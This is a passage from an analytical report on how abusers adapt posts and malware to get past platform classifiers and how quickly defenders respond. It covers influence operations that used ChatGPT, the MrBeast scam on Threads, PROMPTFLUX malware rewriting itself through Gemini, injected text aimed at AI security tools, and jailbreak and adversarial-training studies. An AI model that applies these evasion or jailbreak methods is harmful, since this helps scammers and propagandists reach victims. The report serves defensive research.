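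Most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no engagement, but that doesn't mean a filter stopped them. A complaint about electricity prices is neither hate speech nor fraud, so a content classifier should not block it. The violation is that one team pretends to be many unconnected people, and Meta says it removes such networks for that deception, whatever they post. Influence campaigns are therefore a poor test of whether rewriting gets posts past classifiers.

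A post that passes every filter still needs an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. The user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The tweets were worded differently, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the text alone is unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold difference in views.

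### Planning around detection

The data-centre operators also had ChatGPT write and edit their work reports. One report analysed Facebook's groups, advertising tools, recommendations and reporting system to find ways to reach more people and lose fewer accounts. It recommended believable everyday personas, backup accounts and enough separation between accounts to hide their coordination. It also proposed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences.

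The operators wanted to avoid detection and used a language model to help write up their plans. OpenAI does not report that ChatGPT found a weakness in Facebook's systems or that the plan worked. The proposed tests were meant to find out what attracted an audience, and OpenAI describes no test of which posts a classifier would block. The operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, but OpenAI does not say whether they used it.

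The same OpenAI report describes a different campaign on X, "Tech and Tariffs", which criticised American trade and technology policy. Its accounts interacted with others that falsely claimed someone had exposed ChatGPT users' data. Accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting that post were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's help. The accounts spreading the false claim had apparently not posted any text from OpenAI's models, so the suspensions are weak evidence of how well X detects AI-written posts.

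#### "Cyber special operations"

A much larger effort came to light because a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics.

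In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report showing that what was clearly the same campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other status reports mentioned models running on the operators' own machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, but its refusals and bans would not affect such models.

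The results were modest even by the user's own account. Platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within the first few days. In another update, the user reported that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 posts (0.3%) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify the figures, but people reporting on their own work have more reason to exaggerate success than failure.

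Some of the tactics used platform moderation against the government's critics. The user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, a dissident, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm why. The user also suggested that some fake reports included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. These attackers wanted a false positive, so a platform that removes content more readily to catch disguised abuse could help them.

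Of these influence operators, the ones who came closest to writing for a filter were defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. In some prompts, they asked ChatGPT for posts that would meet Meta's guidelines. But a model that follows this request properly will write a permitted post rather than disguise a forbidden one. The operators also removed long dashes from at least one article, apparently to hide that AI had written it.

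### Automated comments and disposable web addresses

Meta found more automation in a commercial influence operation based in Israel. Its operators connected fake accounts to an AI company's model to automatically generate comments relevant to each post. The comments made the operation's main accounts look popular. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram and 215 Facebook accounts. About 248,000 accounts had followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Meta does not say that the system learned from comments that a filter had blocked.

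Meta has not yet seen large-scale use of AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. Scammers use AI at every stage of their work, but they still have trouble automating the financial parts, such as setting up convincing businesses to receive money and laundering it.

Some of the fastest adaptation in the report involved changing web addresses rather than rewriting posts. Scammers targeting buyers and sellers in Taiwan imitated the parcel-delivery pages of well-known convenience stores and registered slightly altered addresses as quickly as defenders blocked the old ones. Meta began checking newly registered addresses for resemblance to the stores' names and blocked more than 10,000, some before the scammers had used them on its platforms, which eliminated the adaptation lag for those addresses. Meta doesn't say how many addresses it missed.

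### The MrBeast posts on Threads

Scams test content filters better than influence campaigns do because the message itself breaks the rules. In July 2026, the Engadget article *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* reported on a scam that had kept appearing on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, for more than a year.

In one scam, an account replies to a popular post with a meaningless phrase and a blurry screenshot of a fake newspaper article, which claims that the YouTuber MrBeast is giving away money through a website. A second, unrelated picture often follows. The website is a fake casino that shows visitors false winnings and encourages them to deposit money or enter their card details.

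Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, linked the posts to a network of more than 10,000 such sites. Engadget found dozens of accounts promoting the sites, some with hundreds of thousands of views in the previous 30 days. But many of the sites had very little traffic, and nobody knows how many people lost money.

The scammers put the web address inside the picture instead of in the text. Edwards suspects that Meta had been catching addresses in text too quickly. He also believes the network tries many versions of its posts to see which do best. If he's right, these scammers are running an adaptive attack, but he inferred this from the pattern of posts, without access to the scammers' tools. The odd pictures and phrases may also hold readers' attention, which could lead Threads to show the posts to more people.

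Engadget presents no evidence that the scammers used a language model. A model could have written the meaningless phrases, but so could a person or a simple program with a list of sentences.

Meta had removed some of the accounts and did not comment before publication. More posts followed, including a version with a fake CNN article that July. Facebook had been reading text in images since 2018, so the method should not have been new to Meta. Mark Beare of Malwarebytes, another security company, told Engadget that Meta had good detection models but had probably not made the problem a priority.

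This is one of the few public cases with a rough duration. If Meta never had a working defence against this type of post, it had already gone more than a year without adapting. But the posts could also have persisted because the scammers replaced accounts as fast as Meta removed them. Engadget could not see how many replies Meta had blocked or how long each one stayed up. Some of the accounts appeared to belong to ordinary users whom the scammers had hacked, which would have made the posts seem more trustworthy.

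Krebs on Security (2025) had described a similar scam, in which fraudsters used false MrBeast offers to promote more than 1,200 fake gambling sites on Discord and other platforms. Edwards found some of the same web addresses on Threads and in an earlier wave of Discord spam, but that does not show that one group ran both networks.

### Malware that asked Gemini to rewrite it

Antivirus programs often look for signatures, which are fixed patterns found in known malware, much as a platform looks for copies of posts it has removed. An attacker can avoid a match by changing the code while keeping its function.

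Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google identified in June 2025. The program prompted Gemini, Google's language model, for code that antivirus software would miss. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour and to keep the instructions for the next rewrite.

PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing. In one version, its developer had disabled the function that replaced its old code, and another feature limited how often the program could contact Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a victim's device or network in that state. The program also relied on Gemini, which Google controlled. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved and strengthened Gemini's safeguards against similar requests.

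Even a finished version would have been simpler than the loop in EvoHarmBench. It would have rewritten itself on a schedule, and Google describes no step for checking whether antivirus software had caught the previous version. Regular rewriting may be enough to evade a fixed signature, but it would help less against software that watches what a program does, since each version would behave the same way.

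Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2026 reports add more cases, but in none of them does malware automatically revise itself in response to a detector's result. The February edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) introduced HONESTCUE, and the May edition added CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. FRUITSHELL comes from the 2025 report.

| Malware | Role of AI in avoiding detection | Status | Response to a detector |
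|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental | None described; rewrites on a schedule |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini writes the code that downloads more malware | Probably a proof of concept | Its author may have tested versions by hand |
| CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM | A model wrote harmless filler code | Used against Ukrainian organisations | None described |
| FRUITSHELL | Fixed text tries to mislead AI security tools | Used in real operations | None described |

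Of these cases, HONESTCUE comes closest to an adaptive attack. Google found that one user had submitted many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The user may have been checking which versions the products detected. If so, a person was querying the detectors and revising the malware, and a language model supplied only part of the code.

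The filler code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM is similar to the innocent words that spammers added to emails. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times for no useful purpose. Google doesn't report how much the filler helped. FRUITSHELL's fixed text resembles instructions placed in a post for a language-model reviewer.

Few people seem to ask Meta's chatbot for help evading detection. Meta analysed about a month of prompts that its classifier had flagged as possible cyber misuse. Nearly 92% involved code for exploiting software flaws, and only 1% involved evasion, such as getting past antivirus software. People with more advanced plans may have used other models or worded their requests so that the classifier missed them.

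Attackers can build automatic loops for other purposes. PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported in September that an attacker had used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The system fixed its own technical problems and changed its internet addresses without an operator. Neither case involved a content classifier, but both suggest that criminals have the skill to automate the probing of one.

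In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had seen no successful automation by influence campaign operators using Gemini. In May, it found that they had become better at building tools for their work but had still made no breakthrough.

### Why successful evasion could go unreported

None of the cases described by OpenAI, Meta, Google or Engadget involves criminals extracting a platform's classifier. Google reports frequent attempts to copy Gemini but attributes them to companies and researchers.

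This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. An attacker could spread the few thousand queries that Shen and colleagues needed over many accounts and do the rest in private. A platform might notice the accounts without discovering why they had posted.

No company sees the whole process. An AI company sees the prompts people send to its models but not which posts a platform blocks, and it sees nothing if the attacker uses a local model. The platform sees the posts but usually not how someone wrote them. Documenting how an attacker repeatedly rewrites posts to get past a filter would normally require records from both the AI company and the platform, or from the attacker.

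Published cases cover only operations that someone caught. Meta found the networks in its report through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, and concludes from this that behavioural detection still works. But a network that escaped detection by all three would not be in the report. Meta acknowledges a similar problem with its data on cyber misuse, which depend on "where and how we look".

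Victims' reports cannot fill this gap, because people may not recognise a scam. Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated pictures to find targets for gift-card fraud. Many people who saw the pictures took them for ordinary junk and may not have reported them. Another network posed as animal-rescue charities, and many donors probably never realised they had been cheated. A fall in reports can also be ambiguous. Reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. Meta credits this partly to better detection, but scammers also switched to posing as doctors and other local professionals, whose identities are harder to check.

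Removals also hide evidence. OpenAI found only a few traces of the campaign against Takaichi and noted that its evidence was probably incomplete, since platforms had already deleted many of the accounts. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a success rate, because they see neither undetected evasions nor most failed attempts. Companies also have little reason to publish a weakness they haven't fixed, because other attackers could use it.

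These reports count accounts, followers and shares, so they offer no figure comparable to the success rates of about 80% in EvoHarmBench. To produce one, a platform would have to record how many violating posts an operation submitted, how many got past its filters and whether readers still understood them. Without those records, the small number of reports of rewriting loops in real operations could mean that other defences stop them, that nobody has noticed them or that attackers don't need them. The last explanation is plausible for some kinds of abuse. Most of the hateful tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' audit were still online months later, and the MrBeast scammers kept reaching people for over a year with a blurry screenshot.

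## What delay costs: Facebook's Immune System and the 24-hour removal model

The MrBeast posts kept appearing on Threads for more than a year, but that figure doesn't show which part of Meta's response was slow. Adaptation lag has five stages, and a platform can be quick at one and slow at the next:

1. Noticing: a user, a reviewer or a program picks out the new trick among ordinary posts.
2. Labelling: people decide whether the posts break a rule and mark enough examples to train or test a classifier.
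3. Building a fix: engineers write a rule or retrain the classifier.
4. Testing for false positives: they check how much permitted content the fix would block.
5. Deployment: the fix starts working on live posts.

### Nearly four weeks before labelling

TikTok researchers have published unusually detailed figures for the early stages. *When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which TikTok had to update the written guide its labellers use to decide what counts as a violation. In one new kind of clickbait, for example, videos carried "#teamwork" stickers to get people to like or follow an account. The guide covered false promises of interaction but didn't mention that word.

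The table compares the average time for several past updates with the time taken when a language-model agent found the videos and drafted the new guidance.

| Step | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a suspicious video | 4.1 days | 0.7 days |
| Meeting to decide whether the guide already covers it | 7.4 days | No separate step |
| Updating the guide | 14.3 days | 7.0 days (people review the draft) |
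| Total | 25.8 days | 7.7 days |

These totals exclude labelling videos and training a classifier. TikTok still labels videos by hand, which Yu and colleagues call highly time-consuming, though they give no figure.

The finished fix was also incomplete. A classifier trained with the new clickbait guide cut the share of views going to new kinds of clickbait from 0.0047% to 0.0040%, a reduction of 14.9%.

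In 2021, Meta needed several months to collect and label examples of a new violation, according to its *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content*. Neowin's *Meta's new Few-Shot Learner can detect misinformation with fewer or no examples* reported that a system that learned from fewer examples took about six weeks from training to deployment, compared with up to six months for older ones. Some newer designs avoid retraining by changing a written policy or, as in *Case as Judge* (2026), a library of past decisions.

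Platforms could also save time by testing less, but they would then penalise more innocent users by mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that AI often handled the appeals too.

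### Facebook's four phases

Facebook's engineers were designing for speed by 2011. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes software that ran 25 billion checks a day on what users did on the site. It dealt mainly with spam, fake accounts and phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away their passwords.

Stein and colleagues divided the contest into four phases, which repeat:

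| Phase | What happens | What Facebook tried to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack is running and Facebook hasn't noticed | Shorten it with user reports and software that looks for unusual patterns |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed but has no full response yet | Shorten it by building and loading new rules faster |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker hasn't realised | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
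| Mutate | The attacker is looking for a way around the response | Lengthen it by judging attacks on features that are expensive to change |

The Attack and Detect phases together make up the adaptation lag.

To shorten the Detect phase, the engineers changed how they added features, the measurable properties that a classifier uses. Previously, they had to write, review and test code for each new feature, then send it to thousands of machines. They created a small programming language that let them combine existing features and load the result without restarting anything.

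Some useful features still took time to calculate. Facebook could take 10 to 15 milliseconds to update its count of how often a link had appeared in the past hour, but it calculated how many different people had posted the link only once a day. The engineers used both kinds of feature because the slower, more complex ones were harder for attackers to adapt to.

Facebook could lengthen the Defense phase by letting a suspected phishing account see its own messages while hiding them from everyone else. An attacker who checked only from that account would think the messages had arrived.

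The Mutate phase depends on what the attacker has to change. Phishers first used predictable subject lines, which were easy to filter, and then disguised their messages with punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook responded partly by looking at the internet addresses the messages came from, which forced the phishers to use networks of hijacked computers and proxies. Stein (2011) summed up the costs on a slide in *Protecting the Graph*, a talk given the same year: "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" Language models have made text cheaper still. But a platform has to judge the text when the words themselves are the violation, as in hate speech.

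#### Eight hours of phishing

Stein and colleagues plotted one phishing attack hour by hour. It started with a few accounts and grew as victims gave up their passwords and the phishers used the stolen accounts to send more messages. Facebook detected the attack in the eighth hour and began responding immediately, and the number of messages fell as the phishers lost the stolen accounts.

This growth is why the engineers often preferred a quick fix to an accurate one. In their example, a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. That works only for a classifier that checks a small share of activity. About a fifth of Facebook's daily checks, or 5 billion, were on things users wrote or did rather than read, and wrongly flagging 2% of those would have meant 100 million mistakes a day. Facebook could reduce the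 number of mistakes by applying a classifier only to, say, private messages that contained links.

Facebook did some of its testing after deployment. It left a small group of affected users out of each response and checked whether the classifier had been right about them, for instance whether people rejected the friend requests it had labelled as unwanted. Facebook also routed links through its own servers, so it could block a malicious site after a message had been delivered and still protect anyone who hadn't yet clicked.

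The paper is a company's description of its own system. It doesn't report how much any phase changed, and the eight-hour figure is a single example, not an average.

### How long the filter stays open

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how the two sides' speeds combine. An attacker needs A hours to find a variant that works. The defender then needs D hours to close it, after which the attacker starts searching again. Each cycle lasts A + D hours, and the filter is open to the attacker for D of them:

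share of time open = D / (A + D)

| Attacker's search (A) | Defender's lag (D) | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 48 hours | 40% |
| 1 hour | 48 hours | 98% |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 67% |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes | 40% |

Only the ratio between A and D matters. If a language model makes the search 72 times faster, the defender has to become 72 times faster to get back to 40%, so cutting the lag from two days to two hours, a 24-fold improvement, isn't enough.

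TikTok's figures show how hard that would be. Cutting the lag from 25.8 days to 7.7 lowers the open time from 90% to 72% against an attacker who needs three days, but only from 99.8% to 99.5% against one who needs an hour. Adding the time for labelling and training would raise all four percentages.

The formula also assumes that the attacker waits for a block before looking for the next variant. An attacker who keeps searching while the current variant still works gets through the filter more of the time. With a 72-hour search and a 48-hour lag, that attacker would get through for 48 of every 72 hours, or 67% of the time. If the search takes no longer than the lag, the attacker always has a working variant.

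#### When one fix blocks a whole family

So far, each fix has blocked a single variant, and the attacker has needed only an hour to find another. Suppose instead that the defender takes 48 hours to build a fix that blocks every variant of the same kind, and the attacker then needs 72 hours to invent a different kind of disguise. The filter is then open 40% of the time, compared with 67% when the defender took two hours to block one variant. The broad fix would have to take six days to leave the filter open as much as the narrow one did.

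A platform can also block individual variants within two hours while it works on the broad fix. The filter is then open for 32 of the first 48 hours and closed for the next 72, which brings the open time down to 27%.

The breadth of a fix therefore matters as much as its speed. EvoHarmBench does not show whether one fix could stop a whole strategy, because the moderators in that test never changed.

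#### When each attempt costs an account

Suppose the one-hour search takes 12 blocked attempts of five minutes each. If the platform closes the account after every blocked attempt, and a usable replacement takes six hours to set up, the same search takes 72 hours. With a 48-hour lag, the open time falls from 98% to 40%, even though the defender's fixes are no faster.

An attacker can avoid the wait by preparing many accounts in advance, but still has to pay for them. Suppose each account costs $2, so twelve cost $24, and a working variant earns $10 an hour. With a lag of 48 hours, the variant earns $480 and the attacker makes a profit of $456. With a lag of two hours, it earns $20 and the attacker loses $4.

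The open-time formula thus understates the value of a faster response. Cutting the response time from 48 hours to two lowers the open time only from 98% to 67%, but it reduces the earnings from each variant by 96%. Stein and colleagues also targeted the attacker's profit. They wanted to catch fake accounts before the accounts earned anything, because that lowers the amount an attacker can sensibly invest.

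An attacker who tests posts on a private copy of the classifier, as in HateBench, loses accounts only when finished posts fail.

### One post spreading for 24 hours

In the open-time model, D is the time a platform needs to learn a new pattern. A platform that already recognises a pattern can still be slow to remove a particular post, which does more damage the longer it stays up. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) modelled this removal delay in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*.

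They treated a discussion as a chain reaction in which each post prompts others. Let n be the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly prompts. The model requires n to be below 1, so that every chain eventually dies out. Those posts prompt more in turn, and the expected total, including the original, is:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

With n = 0.75, one harmful post leads to a total of four.

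Now suppose the platform removes each harmful post after a fixed delay. A post has time to prompt only m others directly, where m is smaller than n, and the total falls to 1 / (1 − m). The share of harm prevented is:

harm reduction = 1 − (1 − n) / (1 − m)

How far m falls below n depends on the content half-life, the time in which a post prompts half of its direct offspring. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. If a platform removes posts with n = 0.75 after one half-life, m is 0.375 and the total falls from 4 to 1.6. Removal prevents 60% of the harm, more than half, because the missing posts would have prompted others.

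#### Two hashtags

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. About 479,000 used #climatescam, a hashtag associated with climate change denial, and 279,000 used #americafirst or #americansfirst, associated with nationalist politics. The 24-hour figures in the table are theirs, and the others come from putting their median values into their equations.

| Removal after | #climatescam (n = 0.75, half-life 7.5 minutes) | #americafirst (n = 0.44, half-life 14 minutes) |
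|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 58% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 6 hours | 37% | 17% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 7 days | 20% | 9% |

Removal prevents more harm in the #climatescam discussion, even though the half-life of posts there is shorter, because each one sets off a longer chain of posts. To prevent 20% of the harm, a platform would have to remove a typical #americafirst post within 2.2 hours, but could wait more than a day for a typical #climatescam post. Schneider and Rizoiu therefore suggest that people who flag content should concentrate on posts likely to prompt many others. In a plain-language article, *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content*, Rizoiu and Schneider (2023) said that removal even after 24 hours could reduce harmful offspring by up to 50%, with the top of that range applying to highly viral content.

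The benefit of late removal depends heavily on the shape of the model's curve for new posts. Twenty-four hours is more than 190 half-lives for #climatescam, yet about 14% of a post's direct offspring are still to come, because the model uses a power law, which falls steeply at first and then has a long tail. If the rate of new posts halved every 7.5 minutes instead, almost nothing would be left to prevent after a day.

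The estimates also come from a model rather than from observed removals. It assumes that harmful and harmless tweets with the same hashtag spread in the same way, and that the platform finds every harmful descendant and removes it after the same delay. If the platform removed only the original #climatescam post after 24 hours, it would prevent about 10% of the harm instead of 29%.

That assumption fails when a post uses an evasion that the platform cannot yet detect. The classifier passes that post and any others with the same disguise, so each is removed only if someone reports it. A promise to remove posts within 24 hours of a report does not cover posts that nobody reports.

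### Removal times on real platforms

In the summer of 2023, researchers followed 2.6 million Facebook posts from news and entertainment pages. Posts took a median of three hours to get half of their engagement, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, estimated that removals prevented only 24–30% of the engagement the removed posts would otherwise have received. Most of the removed posts were spam, and the study left out ordinary users' posts.

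Illegal content can stay up much longer than 24 hours. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used records that platforms had submitted to a European Union database in 2024. It estimated the average time from posting to removal at 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Copyright cases made up 92% of YouTube's records, so its average is a poor measure of how long abuse stays up. The estimates for hate speech were 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok, and the estimate for fraud on TikTok was 54 days.

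Truong and colleagues then simulated the spread of illegal posts through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal prevented nearly all of the spread when the average delay was under nine hours. With an average delay of one day, it cut the number of times people saw illegal content by about 60%, and beyond 46 days it made almost no difference to how much of that content circulated.

The 60% is far above Schneider and Rizoiu's 13–29% for the same 24 hours, partly because the two models define removal differently. In the simulation, removing a post also deletes every reshared copy at once, and the 24 hours is an average, so the platform removes about a fifth of posts within six hours. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, every post stays up for the full 24 hours, counted from when that post appears.

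Truong and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires removal "expeditiously" but sets no deadline in hours. Schneider and Rizoiu are therefore wrong to describe 24 hours as a legal limit in the EU. German and Austrian laws had set a 24-hour deadline for obviously illegal content.

Such a deadline would also leave most of the delay unchanged. Most platforms already reported a median response time of under 24 hours after being notified of illegal content, so much of any long delay must come before anyone notices the post. Noticing is also the one of the five stages of adaptation lag that faster retraining can't shorten.

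These records don't show how long platforms take to learn a new pattern, because they contain the dates of posting and removal but not the date of detection, which Truong and colleagues want platforms to add. A post that stayed up for 60 days may have been an obvious violation that nobody reported, or it may have carried a disguise that the classifier learned to recognise on day 59. Researchers could estimate how much delay a disguise adds by comparing disguised posts with undisguised ones of the same kind. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) describes such a comparison on the Chinese video platforms Douyin and Kwai, where researchers tracked how long potentially harmful videos aimed at teenagers stayed available with and without a disguise.

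## Training classifiers on attacks before and after they appear

A platform can respond faster to a new way of disguising content if it has already trained its classifier on similar ones, or if it can build a fix from a handful of examples. Adversarial training means training a model on examples designed to fool it. Researchers have obtained such examples by paying people to attack a classifier, by having language models search for content it misclassifies, and by generating variations of the first few attacks that real users try.

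### Twenty people trying to fool a model

In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues described how they built DynaHate, a dataset later used in the Twitch audit. They began with a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets. Twenty trained annotators tried to make the model misclassify both hateful and harmless text, and saw immediately how it classified each entry. After about 10,000 entries, the researchers retrained the model, and the annotators started again on the new version. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

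| Round | Entries that fooled the model | Hateful entries that passed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(Vidgen and colleagues' text gives the last two columns the other way round, but only this order, which their own table uses, fits the total for the first round.)

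The share of entries that fooled the model halved, but after the second round the gain came entirely from fewer false positives, and about a third of the hateful entries still passed. The annotators had become more skilled by then, and from the third round they took ideas from real hate sites, so the later models had harder text to classify. Subtle content fooled the model most often. Over the last three rounds, 55% of entries supporting hateful people or groups fooled it, compared with 18% of threats.

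Part of the early drop may have a different cause. From the second round, half of the entries were small edits that made hateful text harmless or the reverse, for instance by replacing a minority group with "the local council". Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's verdicts, so only the other half were attacks they could revise in response to feedback.

The project paid annotators £16 an hour and took four months, or about a month per round. That pace suits strengthening a classifier in general better than responding to a new scam.

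### Searching for kinds of abuse nobody has tried

Language models write attacks much faster than people do, but the results tend to resemble the examples they started from. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, set three requirements for a useful discovery:

- It fools the classifier.
- It keeps its label, so a toxic comment is still toxic after rewriting.
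- It is new in kind, meaning that it belongs to a category of abuse missing from the starting examples.

The researchers used comments from online news forums and five categories: identity attacks, insults, obscenity, threats and sexually explicit text. They withheld one category at a time, gave each method 25 comments from outside that category, and tested the new comments it produced on Perspective. A language model, PaLM 2, judged whether each one belonged to the withheld category. The ranges below cover all five categories.

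| Method | Fooled Perspective | New in kind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 6–20% | 10–34% | 0–2% |
| Polyjuice: an early language model, GPT-2, rewrites the comment in set ways | 35–49% | 5–14% | 0–5.4% |
| Discover-Adapt: PaLM 2 names a kind of toxicity, then rewrites the comment to fit it | 22–32% | 14–26% | 1.2–5% |

Polyjuice was best at fooling Perspective, but its comments seldom left their original categories. No method both fooled Perspective and changed the category more than 5.4% of the time, and even that figure may be too high. PaLM 2 identified the categories correctly only 76–86% of the time, so its mistakes could account for many of the apparent successes. The scores also did not separately measure whether comments kept their label, and some may have counted as successes because they were no longer toxic.

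The withheld category was new to the generator, but Perspective may already have been trained on many threats and insults. The experiment therefore shows how far a search moves from its starting point, but is weaker evidence of whether the search would find abuse that a classifier was never trained on.

A yield of 5% could still be worthwhile, since a platform can generate a million comments cheaply, but it would then have to find the 50,000 usable ones. That takes a judge that recognises disguised abuse better than the classifier does, and a platform with such a judge might prefer to use it on posts directly.

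Current models are far stronger than GPT-2 and PaLM 2, and newer methods train the attacker as well as the defender. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play for chat models, in which the attacker adapts as the defender improves. Self-play was a more scalable way to make the defender robust than an attacker that did not learn, even one that could query the defender and refine its attacks. Training against several defenders at once also made the attacks more varied, which addresses the weakness that Lal and colleagues found. The experiments tested attacks on chat models, so they don't show how many new kinds of disguised post the method would find.

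### Turning one attack into a thousand

A defender can also wait for an attack and try to get as much as possible out of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on jailbreaks, using a filter that checks requests before they reach a chatbot. The most successful version had four steps:

1. The developer observes a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
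3. Engineers fine-tune the filter on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.
4. They adjust the threshold so that, on the training data, the system refuses requests as often as it did before.

Researchers tried six jailbreak strategies on three chatbots. After a filter had learned from one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%. For variants the filter had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, it fell by 93.6%. If half of all attempts had worked before, about 0.2% of the new attacks and 3% of the unseen variants would work afterwards.

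When engineers trained the filter only on the observed jailbreaks, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting seen and unseen variants together. Adding generated prompts, with 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, cut this to about 1.3%. Automatically written text patterns, a modern form of the banned-word list, also worked well against familiar strategies but lost more of their effect on unseen variants.

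All five defences that Peng and colleagues tested made the chatbots refuse more harmless requests. They describe the increase for the fine-tuned filter as minimal and show it only in a graph. The test was also rather easy, because the harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose creators had removed inappropriate material, leaving few borderline cases. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that training on other WildChat requests probably helped the filter recognise harmless ones.

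#### From chatbots to posts

Peng and colleagues did not test rapid response on platform content, where attacks would be harder to notice. They assume that a developer can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards by checking the chatbot's answers, which may be plainly harmful even when the request was disguised. A disguised post produces no answer to check, so the platform has to rely on user reports, reviewers or the behaviour of the account.

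Harmless posts are also harder to distinguish from harmful ones than WildChat requests are from jailbreaks. When violations are as rare as hate speech, even a low false positive rate wrongly flags many posts.

Rapid response works best when a single failure does little damage, because the defender needs some failures to learn from. This gives platforms an advantage, since one spam advert that gets through is much less serious than one set of instructions for a weapon. The method should also suit repetitive scams, which provide many similar examples, better than individual threats.

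"Rapid" also refers to the number of examples, since the main results aren't measured in hours. Generating examples could shorten the labelling stage that took Meta months in 2021, but only after someone has noticed the attack.

### Why old attacks may not cover the next one

The DynaHate models show that the benefit of retraining can be narrow. Vidgen and colleagues tested every version on text set aside from each round. Each score is the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text, as in HateBench, but on a scale of 0 to 100.

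| Training data | Round 1 text | Round 2 text | Round 3 text | Round 4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Older datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Older datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the first round doubled the classifier's score on similar text, but lowered its score on third-round text and did not improve its score on fourth-round text. Training on the second round improved scores on text from all later rounds. The second round had about as many entries as the first but was more varied. It included the small edits, and annotators had a list of known weaknesses to explore.

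A classifier learns whatever most easily separates its training examples, which may have little to do with what makes some of them hateful. Some annotators working for Vidgen and colleagues wrote the same sentence repeatedly, changing only the group. The model could learn the sentence pattern and still miss the same idea in other words, so the researchers banned such templates.

Research on AI agents shows the same problem more directly. *CoDeL* (2026) studies instructions that attackers hide in material an agent reads. It trained an attacker and a defender together, then repeated the training with one side frozen.

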